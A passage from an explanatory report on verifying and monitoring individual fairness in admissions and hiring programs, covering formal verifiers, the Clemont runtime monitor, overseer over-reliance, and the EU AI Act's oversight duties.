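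| GC4 | 24 | fair | 40 seconds |
| GC1 | 64 | unknown | 1,800 seconds |
| GC2 | 114 | unknown | 1,800 seconds |
| GC5 | 138 | unknown | 1,800 seconds |

GC3 finished two seconds before the limit, so on a slightly slower computer PyFair would have proved only one network fair. The times for GC3 and GC4 show that the number of neurons does not reliably predict how long a proof takes.

### Counting the unfair inputs in decision trees

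Verifiers do better with tree ensembles, which add up the results of many decision trees and, like a single tree, treat everyone in a box alike. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* introduced a tool called BoxQTE in December 2025. It uses a solver to search for pairs of boxes that contain unfair pairs of people, then calculates from the boxes' sizes what share of all possible inputs belongs to at least one unfair pair.

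The tool gave an exact answer in all 25 of its main tests, taking 131 seconds on average. Each ensemble had 50 trees of at most three levels. An approach based on earlier tools for neural networks, including *FairQuant* (2024), finished five to nine of the 25 tests within ten minutes, depending on how it split the input space.

A proof can distinguish a fair program from an unfair one when search-based testers find no unfair input in either. Four such testers had an hour for each task, while BoxQTE needed 50 seconds on average. On data about law students, two of the testers, AFT and SG, found no unfair input for either of two protected attributes. For one attribute, BoxQTE proved in less than a tenth of a second that there were none. For the other, it took almost four minutes to determine that 0.09 percent of all inputs were unfair.

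BoxQTE has an advantage over the testers because it can see the trees, while they had only black-box access. Its work grows steeply with the size of the ensemble because the number of boxes typically grows exponentially. When the tool allowed similar people's numerical features to differ by up to a tenth of the range, it took more than nine minutes on the law data, close to the ten-minute limit.

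### Building the guarantee into training

A developer could also try to train a network to be fair from the start. *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, August 2025) proposes beginning with a network whose weights are random and close to zero. Such a network has learned almost nothing, so it is easy to verify. Fairify proved all of the paper's six starting networks fair, and the longest proof covered 16,000 parts in 38 minutes.

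Training then has to preserve this fairness. Zhang and Sun's algorithm sometimes replaces a person's protected attribute with a random value. They choose the probability of replacement so that the attribute's effects on the weight updates cancel out on average. Training on census data took only 2 percent longer than usual. Across nine combinations of dataset and attribute, accuracy fell by about 0.7 percentage points on average, though by almost five on the COMPAS data.

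Zhang and Sun conclude that the finished networks are provably fair. This seems too strong, because their main theorem shows only that an updated network is "expected to be individually fair". Effects that cancel on average can still leave a small bias in a particular network. They also changed the protected attribute of every person in the test data and found that no decision changed, but finding no unfair pairs in the test data doesn't prove that none exist. Running Fairify on the trained networks would have been a better check, even if it had finished only some parts of the input space.

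### What a verifier has proved at its timeout

An answer of "unknown" doesn't show whether the unresolved part contains an unfair pair, but it doesn't undo the proofs for other parts. When Fairify stopped on BM8, it had proved 16 parts fair, 13 for the original network and three for a reduced one. The unfair pairs it found later don't contradict those 13 proofs, because the pairs are outside those parts.

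A search that times out has ruled out only the candidates it tried, so it does not close any part of the input space. A verifier that has closed 3,000 parts has ruled out every candidate in each of them. Someone with an applicant's data could check whether the applicant falls in a closed part, and the answer would stay valid until the program changed.

BoxQTE starts with the largest boxes because the size of the finished parts matters more than their number. As it runs, it updates a lower and upper bound on the unfair share of the input space. If it has finished 90 percent of the space and found that 2 percent of the whole space is unfair, the unfair share must be between 2 and 12 percent. Unlike the statistical bounds in the previous section, this range is certain.

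When the two people can differ in features other than the protected one, splitting the input space can put them in different parts, and separate proofs for each part would miss that pair. Fairify avoids this by not splitting any feature that it allows to differ. The problem does not arise when John is fixed, because the verifier splits only the space of synthetic candidates and compares each part with him.

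### Running a verifier beside the monitor

A proof for the whole domain does not have to finish in the time allowed for one decision. The university could start the proof when the vendor delivers a new version of the program and use the result for every applicant that year. For a tree ensemble like those in BoxQTE's tests, the proof would take minutes. A proof would make the monitor's search unnecessary for the condition it covers, but Unica would still need the monitor for the rest of her contract.

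If the whole domain is too hard to verify at once, the verifier could check each applicant separately. Research on image classifiers gives some idea of how long this would take. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gave a verifier 45 seconds for each check around a particular input, and between 1 and 5 percent of the checks timed out in its main experiments. At 45 seconds each, checking 4,096 applicants would take one machine about 51 hours. This is feasible if the university has a few weeks.

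But these checks may be easier than checking a fairness contract, because they cover only small changes to an input, while the illustrative f also limits the scores of candidates who differ considerably from John. The task quickly becomes harder as more of the input can change. *FocusBranch* (2026), which checks whether changing a few pixels can alter an image's label, succeeded in 99.8 percent of cases with three pixels but in only 87.8 percent of all cases with three to six, even though each check had at least half an hour.

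A verifier could also prove as much of John's surroundings fair as it can, leaving the monitor to run all its trials on the rest. Suppose the verifier has proved fairness for 99 percent of the distribution from which the monitor draws, and 3,000 independent draws from the other 1 percent find no violation. Then, with 95 percent confidence, at most 0.001 percent of the whole distribution is unfair. This bound is a hundred times lower than the same number of draws could give without the verifier.

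None of this is yet realistic for a scoring program built on a large language model. The largest network in SABRE's tests had fewer than 10,000 neurons, while large language models have billions of weights. Zhang and Sun did train a network with 8.4 million weights, but their method avoids verifying the finished network. If its scoring program were built on a large language model, Unica would have to rely on the monitor's search.

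## Monitors that compare only real inputs

Unica can check a scoring program built on a large language model using only the scores it gives real applicants. Each time the program scores an applicant, she could compare the score with those of similar earlier applicants. In *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues present Clemont, a public tool that automates this comparison. It reads each decision as the program makes it and raises an alarm if a similar earlier input received a dissimilar output. It doesn't invent inputs or run the program itself.

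### A condition on past decisions

The condition uses two numbers. Inputs count as similar if their distance is at most ε, and the outputs of similar inputs may differ by at most δ. Let (x₁, z₁), …, (xₙ, zₙ) be the decisions so far, where each z is the program's output for the input x. They satisfy runtime input-output robustness if, for every i and j,

dIn(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ ε implies dOut(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≤ δ.

The name is general because the condition also applies to image classifiers, which should give nearly identical pictures the same label. For people, it amounts to a fairness contract with the constant limit discussed earlier. Unlike func-fairness, it compares only pairs in which both members are actual inputs. A program that is func-fair for a group of applicants under such a contract therefore satisfies the runtime condition for them, but the reverse is not always true.

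Suppose four people apply to the one-number program from the first section, with ε set to 1 percentage point and δ to 5 points.

| Order of arrival | Test result | Score | Earlier applicants within ε | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 percent | 60 | none | no |
| 2 | 75 percent | 78 | none | no |
| 3 | 69 percent | 58 | the first, with 60 | no |
| 4 | 71 percent | 75 | the first, with 60 | yes |

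With the alarm, Clemont returns a witness set of all earlier decisions that conflict with the new one. Here, that is only the decision on the first applicant. That applicant's score raised no alarm because nobody similar had applied yet. If Unica had already rejected that applicant, she would have to reopen the file. A university that waits for all applications before deciding avoids this problem.

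An alarm is correct even if the program is partly random or the vendor updates it between two applicants, because two similar people did receive dissimilar scores. But the alarm doesn't show whether chance, an update or a lasting flaw in the program caused the difference.

### Finding similar earlier inputs

Gupta and colleagues reduce the task to fixed-radius nearest neighbour search, which finds every stored point within a given distance of a new one. They treat each decision as a point, an input paired with its output. The distance between two decisions is the distance between their inputs if their outputs differ by more than δ, and infinite otherwise. Every stored decision within ε of the new one then belongs in the witness set.

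The simplest method compares each new decision with all earlier ones. For 4,096 applicants, this takes about 8.4 million comparisons, none of which requires running the program again.

A spatial index such as a k-d tree lets the search skip many of these comparisons. The tree repeatedly splits the space of inputs in two, so the search can ignore regions too far from the new input. This works well only with few features. For n stored decisions and d features, the search time grows roughly with n^(1−1/d), plus the time to list the neighbours. With 48,800 decisions, this expression is about 220 for two features but about 23,800 for fifteen, almost half the number of stored decisions.

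Another index, called SNN, gives each input a single number and sorts the inputs by it. The numbers are chosen so that if two inputs' numbers differ by more than ε, the inputs are also more than ε apart. The search can discard most inputs by their numbers and check the rest directly. SNN works with ordinary straight-line distance, but not when the distance is the largest difference in any one feature.

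Both indexes are designed for a fixed collection, but Clemont's collection grows with every decision. Clemont therefore keeps the newest decisions in a separate list, which it checks in full, and periodically rebuilds the index to include them.

The third method uses a binary decision diagram, a compact way to store a yes-or-no function of many binary variables. Clemont divides each numerical feature into intervals of width ε, so that every input falls in a box, and uses the diagram to record which boxes contain earlier inputs. If the new input's box and all adjacent boxes are empty, no earlier input is similar. An earlier input in the same box is always similar to the new one, but an earlier input in an adjacent box may not be, so Clemont compares the two directly. For example, if ε is one year of age, people aged 34.9 and 35.1 are similar but people aged 34.0 and 35.9 are not, even though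 both pairs fall in the same two adjacent intervals. This method requires the largest-difference distance.

All these methods are exact. Faster approximate methods exist, but they can miss neighbours or report false ones.

### What Clemont detected, and how quickly

Gupta and colleagues ran Clemont on three standard fairness data sets, with ε at 0.16 and distance measured as the largest difference in any feature. The decisions came from the neural networks of two other teams (Ruoss and colleagues; Khedr and Shoukry), each of which had trained an ordinary network and a fairer one for each data set. The table shows the percentage of decisions that raised an alarm.

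| Data set | Decisions | Ruoss, ordinary | Ruoss, fairer | Khedr and Shoukry, ordinary | Khedr and Shoukry, fairer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German (credit) | 1,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| Adult (income) | 48,800 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 23.2 | 2.5 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 6,200 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 55.4 | 40.6 |

Training for fairness helped, but the monitor still raised an alarm on two in five COMPAS decisions by one of the fairer networks. Some of these alarms may not reflect serious unfairness, because the networks were classifiers, and any classification threshold can separate two nearly identical people. The alarm rate also depends on how many similar people a data set contains, so a low rate on a small data set is weak evidence of fairness.

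Clemont was fast on all three data sets.

| Data set | Features | Exhaustive comparison, ms per decision | k-d tree | Binary decision diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 31 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| Adult | 15 | 0.69 | 1.21 | 5.38 |
| COMPAS | 18 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 4.50 |

Exhaustive comparison was fastest or nearly tied for fastest, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to the small number of decisions. At these speeds, checking all 4,096 of Unica's applicants would take a second or two. In a longer test with 10.5 million records from a physics data set and made-up outputs, the decision diagrams were fastest when there were few features and ε was large.

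Clemont neither runs nor analyses the program, so the program's size doesn't matter. The largest network in the image tests had 366 million weights, far more than the verifiers in the previous section could handle. Clemont's speed does depend on the number of features. Exhaustive comparison took 0.26 seconds per picture for pictures with about 150,000 features.

### What the absence of an alarm proves

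If Clemont has raised no alarm, the decisions so far contain no unfair pair. When the later decision in any pair arrived, Clemont either compared it with the earlier one or ruled the earlier one out as too distant. The proof requires an exact search and a complete record of past decisions.

This is consistent with the earlier result that no finite set of observations can establish that a system is fair. The runtime condition applies only to the finite record so far, and the next applicant may violate it. The proof also doesn't cover comparisons between an applicant and someone who never applied.

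The proof can also hold for a particular person only because nobody was similar enough to compare with them. Suppose John is one of 4,096 candidates for the hiring job, and the contract allows a difference of 0.1 between candidates within 0.05 of each other. If the candidates' marks were spread evenly over all possible values, John would have an average of about 0.4 other candidates within 0.05 of him, and a 69 percent chance of having none. Real candidates cluster, so he would probably have more neighbours, but a candidate with an unusual history might have none. Clemont could address this by reporting how many similar people it found for each candidate, even when it raises no alarm.

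### The two monitors on the same cases

Clemont detects the large jump in the skill subscore under P′ only if someone like Synclair has applied. The monitor of Biewer and colleagues can generate an applicant like her, and it has about a 70 percent chance of finding the jump in 200 trials that each replace one of John's marks.

Clemont seems to have an advantage on the small-box example from the section on incompleteness, where the program gives 0.2 to candidates in the box and 0.7 to everyone else. Suppose one applicant has 0.54 in each of the first four marks and 0.24 in skill, just outside the box, and another has 0.56 and 0.26, just inside. They are 0.02 apart, so Clemont raises an alarm as soon as both have applied. A search that replaces only one mark of the outside applicant can never find the box, because all five marks have to change.

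However, the same search would easily detect the unfairness when it checks the applicant inside the box, because changing any one mark can move that applicant out. About 17 percent of trials would find an unfair pair. So the search is likely to miss a real pair only if it can't easily reach either person from the other. This may be more common in programs with hundreds of features, since two real people can differ in many features at once, in combinations that a proposal scheme would rarely produce.

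### Program runs or memory

The searching monitor has to run the program extra times on its synthetic inputs, about 820,000 times for Unica's applicants at 200 trials each. Clemont needs no extra runs, so it also works where a vendor forbids test inputs or charges for each run.

Clemont instead has to keep every past decision. Monitors that compare several runs of a system generally have this problem. *Efficient Monitoring of Hyperproperties using Prefix Trees* (2021) reduces it by storing runs in a tree, where partly equal runs can share storage. For a university, the memory use hardly matters. Exhaustive comparison used 250 megabytes for the 48,800 Adult decisions and 220 megabytes for the 1,000 German ones, so most of that memory was probably fixed overhead. But it used 64 gigabytes for the 10,000 large pictures.

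Privacy may be the bigger drawback. The university has to keep old applicants' data, because once it deletes a person's file, Clemont can no longer compare anyone with that person. A witness set also consists of real people's records, so Unica could not simply show it to an applicant who asked why the monitor had flagged their score.

Monitors of group fairness, such as the FairMon tool by Baumeister and colleagues, instead check whether rates differ between groups, and they can often store much less. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, model decisions as coin tosses and show that a monitor can track the average outcome by storing only the current average and the number of tosses.

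### Starting the search from earlier applicants

The university could combine the two monitors. When John applies, it could first compare him with its stored decisions, which requires no program runs. If this reveals no unfair pair, it could then run FairnessMonitor with a small change, so that the search starts from the similar applicants it found instead of from John. FairnessMonitor would still compare every synthetic input with John.

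An example with P′ and the illustrative f shows how this could help. Suppose an earlier applicant had the same marks as John except for a skill mark of 0.14. Both received 0.67, so Clemont raises no alarm. As shown earlier, a search that starts from John, changes the skill mark by 0.01 at a time and accepts only lower fairness scores never leaves him. If it starts from the earlier applicant instead, it has an even chance of trying 0.13 first and so reaching Synclair. If it tries 0.15 first, the score falls from 0.108 to 0.090, and the search moves back to John.

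Starting the search from several earlier applicants at different distances from John would be safer than starting from those with the lowest fairness scores. Because this f grows with distance, the lowest scores often belong to the people most like John, and the useful starting point here has a fairly high score. The monitor should also reserve some trials for John's own data, since there may be no similar earlier applicants.

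Storing the synthetic inputs as well may help more. After 4,096 searches of 200 trials each, the university would have about 819,000 synthetic people with known scores. If their marks were spread evenly, about 75 of them would be within 0.05 of John, compared with 0.4 real applicants. If Clemont's time on the Adult data grows in proportion to the number of stored decisions, comparing John with all of them would take about 25 milliseconds, half as long as one run of the program. The monitor would have to ignore pairs in which both people are synthetic and discard the stored scores whenever the vendor changed the program.

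No published experiment seems to have tested this combination for fairness. The closest evidence is the speed-up that Chalupa and colleagues got from constructed runs when checking a security condition that requires runs with the same public inputs to have the same public outputs. This condition resembles a fairness contract with ε and δ both set to zero. The result supports adding invented cases to real ones, but it doesn't show whether earlier applicants are better starting points than John himself.

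## How a human overseer should read the result

Most of the searches Unica hears about will have found no violation, as happens for 4,093 of the 4,096 applicants in her story. Biewer and colleagues warn that an overseer could mistake this outcome for proof that the program treats the applicant fairly, which they expect would lead overseers to trust the program too much. They want the tool's design to prevent this mistake.

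An overseer who trusts the monitor too much could catch fewer unfair decisions than she would without it. Suppose the program is unfair to 100 applicants, and Unica would notice 30 of them by reading the files herself. A monitor with a detection rate of 0.2 finds 20. If she keeps reading the other files as carefully as before, and the cases the monitor missed are no harder for her than the rest, she notices 24 more, for a total of 44. If she takes "no violation found" to mean "fair" and stops reading those files, only the monitor's 20 are found. For an overseer who stops reading, the monitor helps only if its detection rate is higher than her own.

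*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats the overseer's task as a signal detection problem. Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well people can tell unfair outputs from fair ones and how readily they call an output unfair. A reassuring message could make Unica less ready to object without making her better at telling the two apart.

### How people respond to biased advice

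A hiring study gives some reason to worry that people will follow biased AI recommendations. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations, picking three of five candidates to interview in each round. Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or neutral ones. When the simulated AI favoured one group, they chose that group's candidates up to 90 percent of the time. However, the résumés were deliberately similar in quality, so a participant with no strong preference had little reason to reject the advice.

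In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan, either alone or with advice from one of two AI systems. One system ignored gender and nationality. The other used both, and the researchers warned participants that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants were equally likely to follow either system. The EU Policy Lab (2025), a European Commission team, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

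That warning was about the system as a whole. A fairness monitor can identify a particular score and counterpart, which may be harder to ignore. There is also some evidence that overseers can help in practice. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) measured gender fairness on a real recruitment platform, with higher scores being fairer. The AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699 on their own and 0.791 after recruiters had chosen among them. When recruiters searched for candidates themselves, the score was 0.813.

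Better information does not reliably improve human oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) reports inconsistent benefits from training overseers and from adding confidence scores to a system's outputs. People who never see the monitor's reports may also trust the program more because it is monitored. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article for general readers, cites strong evidence that involving a human makes people more willing to accept AI, but only limited evidence that human involvement reduces AI's risks.

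### Do people understand fairness displays?

Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, gave a fairness dashboard to 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. It displayed four measures of fairness for a program that suggests vacancies, and 42 of the 70 participants correctly named the group that fared worst on an attribute they had chosen. But after using the dashboard, participants had a median score of only 43 percent on a test of how it worked. How well they felt they understood it correlated more strongly with their familiarity with fairness metrics (0.51) than with their test scores (0.26). An overseer who has seen many fairness reports could therefore misread one while feeling sure they understand it.

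Another experiment seems at first to show that such displays make decisions fairer. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 non-experts to grant or deny parole. Each person made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The average gap between a person's accuracy for Black and white candidates was 27 percentage points without AI and 11 with the charts.

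However, chance alone makes this gap smaller when people make more decisions. Someone who is right 60 percent of the time for both groups would show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions and 14 over 32. Daish and colleagues say a simulation before the study showed that the unequal numbers made no significant difference, but that is hard to reconcile with this calculation. The charts did not significantly change how often people agreed with the AI (59 percent without them and 57 percent with them), and they made the tool harder to use.

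None of these experiments tested a monitor that searches for an unfair counterpart. Biewer and colleagues planned user studies that would, but no report of them seems to have appeared as of December 2026. The idea that overseers would misread a search that found nothing is therefore plausible but untested.

### A misleading report and an accurate one

Suppose the monitor has checked John, the candidate in the hiring example, under program P. A careless designer might display this:

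> Fairness check passed. Fairness score: 1.00 out of 1.00. The program treated John fairly.

The score could come straight from the published algorithm, which may compare John with himself and return 1 even after trying Synthia. An accurate report would look more like this:

> The monitor found no violation for John, but an unfair pair may still exist. It checked his score against version 2 of the hiring contract, which limits how far his score may differ from those of candidates with similar marks. It tested 200 invented candidates. It drew 100 at random, changing each of John's marks by up to 10 percentage points, and chose the other 100 by a guided search that changed one mark at a time. The candidate who came closest to forming an unfair pair with John had 19 percent for skill instead of his 20, and otherwise the same marks. That candidate scored 0.50 and John scored 0.53, a difference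 that is 82 percent of what the contract allows. Based on the 100 random draws alone, the monitor can state with 95 percent confidence that at most 3 percent of the candidates within 10 percentage points of John on every mark form an unfair pair with him.

The number of trials means little without the search method. The report should also state which distribution the bound applies to, or Unica might think it covers all possible candidates. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), a study of fairness monitoring in hiring, also recommends showing a confidence interval or margin of error beside each fairness metric. If the university has measured how often its search finds planted unfairness, the report should include that rate, since Unica needs it to judge how much doubt remains.

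Unica may stop reading even an accurate report carefully when she has seen its first sentence 4,000 times. Verheyden and colleagues suggest giving users short quiz questions while they use a system, and one question here could be whether a search that found nothing rules out an unfair pair. The university could also have her read a random sample of the files without a known violation, before she sees the monitor's report. This would keep her in practice and might reveal unfairness that the search misses.

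### Responding to a violation

When the monitor reports a violation, Unica should set the program's score aside until she has looked at the pair. If the score can vary between runs, she should have the monitor test the pair again. An unfair pair is not always discrimination, so she then has to judge whether the counterpart is plausible, which of the two scores looks wrong, and whether there is a good reason for the difference.

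A violation can also count against the applicant. One of the three flagged applicants in Unica's story is another John, whose counterpart scored much lower. Unica finds that he has a degree from an infamous online university, a grade average of 1.8 and a test result of 13 percent, and she rejects him. Biewer and colleagues count this as a success, because the program's error had favoured him. But the search is partly random, so it may miss another applicant with an equally inflated score, who then remains under consideration. Before rejecting anyone on this basis, the university should check whether the same fault has helped others.

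If the monitor finds many violations or a worrying pattern, Biewer and colleagues recommend that the university stop using the program until someone has explained them. If the program is systematically unfair, the university should probably remove it or restrict it to uses where the problem does not arise. It should also report significant findings to the developer.

They do not set a limit on how many violations are acceptable. The university should set one before the season starts, because stopping midway is expensive and an overseer may feel pressure to explain the violations away. In interviews and workshops after their experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. Participants also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

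### Looking for patterns in the logs

A single report concerns only one applicant. As future work, Biewer and colleagues propose analysing a log of all reports to find out whether the program treats some groups unfairly more often than others. The analysts could link the log to gender or ethnicity without giving that information to the program or to Unica.

The log would have to record who got the higher score in each unfair pair, because otherwise a group the program often favours would look the same as one it often harms. Different detection rates could also mislead the analysts. Suppose the program is unfair to 5 percent of the applicants in each of two groups, but the search finds 80 percent of the cases in the first group and 40 percent in the second. The log would then contain violations for 4 percent of the first group and 2 percent of the second. The university could check for this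 by planting the same kinds of unfairness near applicants from each group.

Three violations among 4,096 applicants would be far too few for most such comparisons. *Co-designing for Compliance* recommends that a monitor report a result for a group only when the group has a minimum number of candidates. A university might have to combine several years of logs to reach that minimum, and it could combine only years in which the program and the contract stayed the same.

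### Applicants who learn from their counterparts

Applicants who see their full reports could use them to game the program. Under P′, a candidate with a skill mark of 0.13 might learn that an otherwise identical counterpart with 0.14 scored 0.18 higher. If candidates fill in the skill mark themselves, a slight exaggeration would be enough to get the higher score. Applicants could also pool their reports to find other places where the program's score jumps. Even a report without a violation reveals a counterpart and that counterpart's score.

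The danger of showing applicants the report depends on what they can change and when they see it. Alexa cannot change which university she attended, and a report that arrives after the final decision is useless for that year's application. Fixing the program would also make the information useless for later applications, so secrecy matters most for faults that the university intends to leave in place. That is an uncomfortable reason to withhold evidence from someone like Alexa. A reasonable compromise would be to tell applicants about a violation once the decision is final, and to give the complete pair to an independent reviewer or a court if they challenge the decision.

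### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act classifies programs for university admissions and for selecting job applicants as high-risk, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, including admissions and hiring. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices, it moved the date to 2 August 2028.

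Article 14 requires the provider, usually the vendor, to design the program so that people can oversee it effectively, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand the program's limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. A screen that displays "Fairness check passed" when the search merely found no unfair pairs would work against these aims.

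Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the program, here the university, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor the program in use. If the university has reason to believe that the program poses a risk, for example to fundamental rights, it must inform the vendor and the authorities and suspend use. A series of cases like Alexa's could be reason enough, but one broken fairness contract would not necessarily be, because the contract is not a legal standard.

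Biewer and colleagues argue that the law requires people to use technical measures such as their monitor "if this is the only way to ensure effective human oversight". Baum and colleagues repeat the claim, citing the text the European Parliament adopted in March 2024.

If the law demands effective oversight and only one tool can provide it, a vendor has to supply that tool or keep the program off the market. But there will rarely be only one such tool. The university could test every possible input to the program in Unica's story in about a day. For other programs, it could use a verifier or compare real applicants with one another. The claim that only one tool will do is most plausible for a large language model that scores unusual applicants, because a verifier does not work on such a model and there may be no similar applicants to compare them with.

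The condition also assumes that the monitor would make oversight effective, which nobody has yet shown. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes oversight of an AI that evaluates applicants. The goals of that oversight include checking whether the evaluation suits each applicant and whether the system works properly for groups. A search for unfair pairs could help with these goals but could not meet them alone.

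It is also unclear who would have the duty. Article 14 is addressed to the vendor, while Article 26 lets the university decide how to use its own resources to carry out the oversight measures the vendor specifies. If the vendor has not specified a fairness monitor, these two articles do not seem to require the university to add one. If the vendor supplies both the monitor and the contract, the university may disagree with the vendor about what is fair. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a vendor that sets its own minimum selection rates for minority groups, and raises the question of whether the overseer would be bound by the vendor's interpretation of fairness. Courts will have little opportunity to settle such questions before the duties begin to apply in December 2027.
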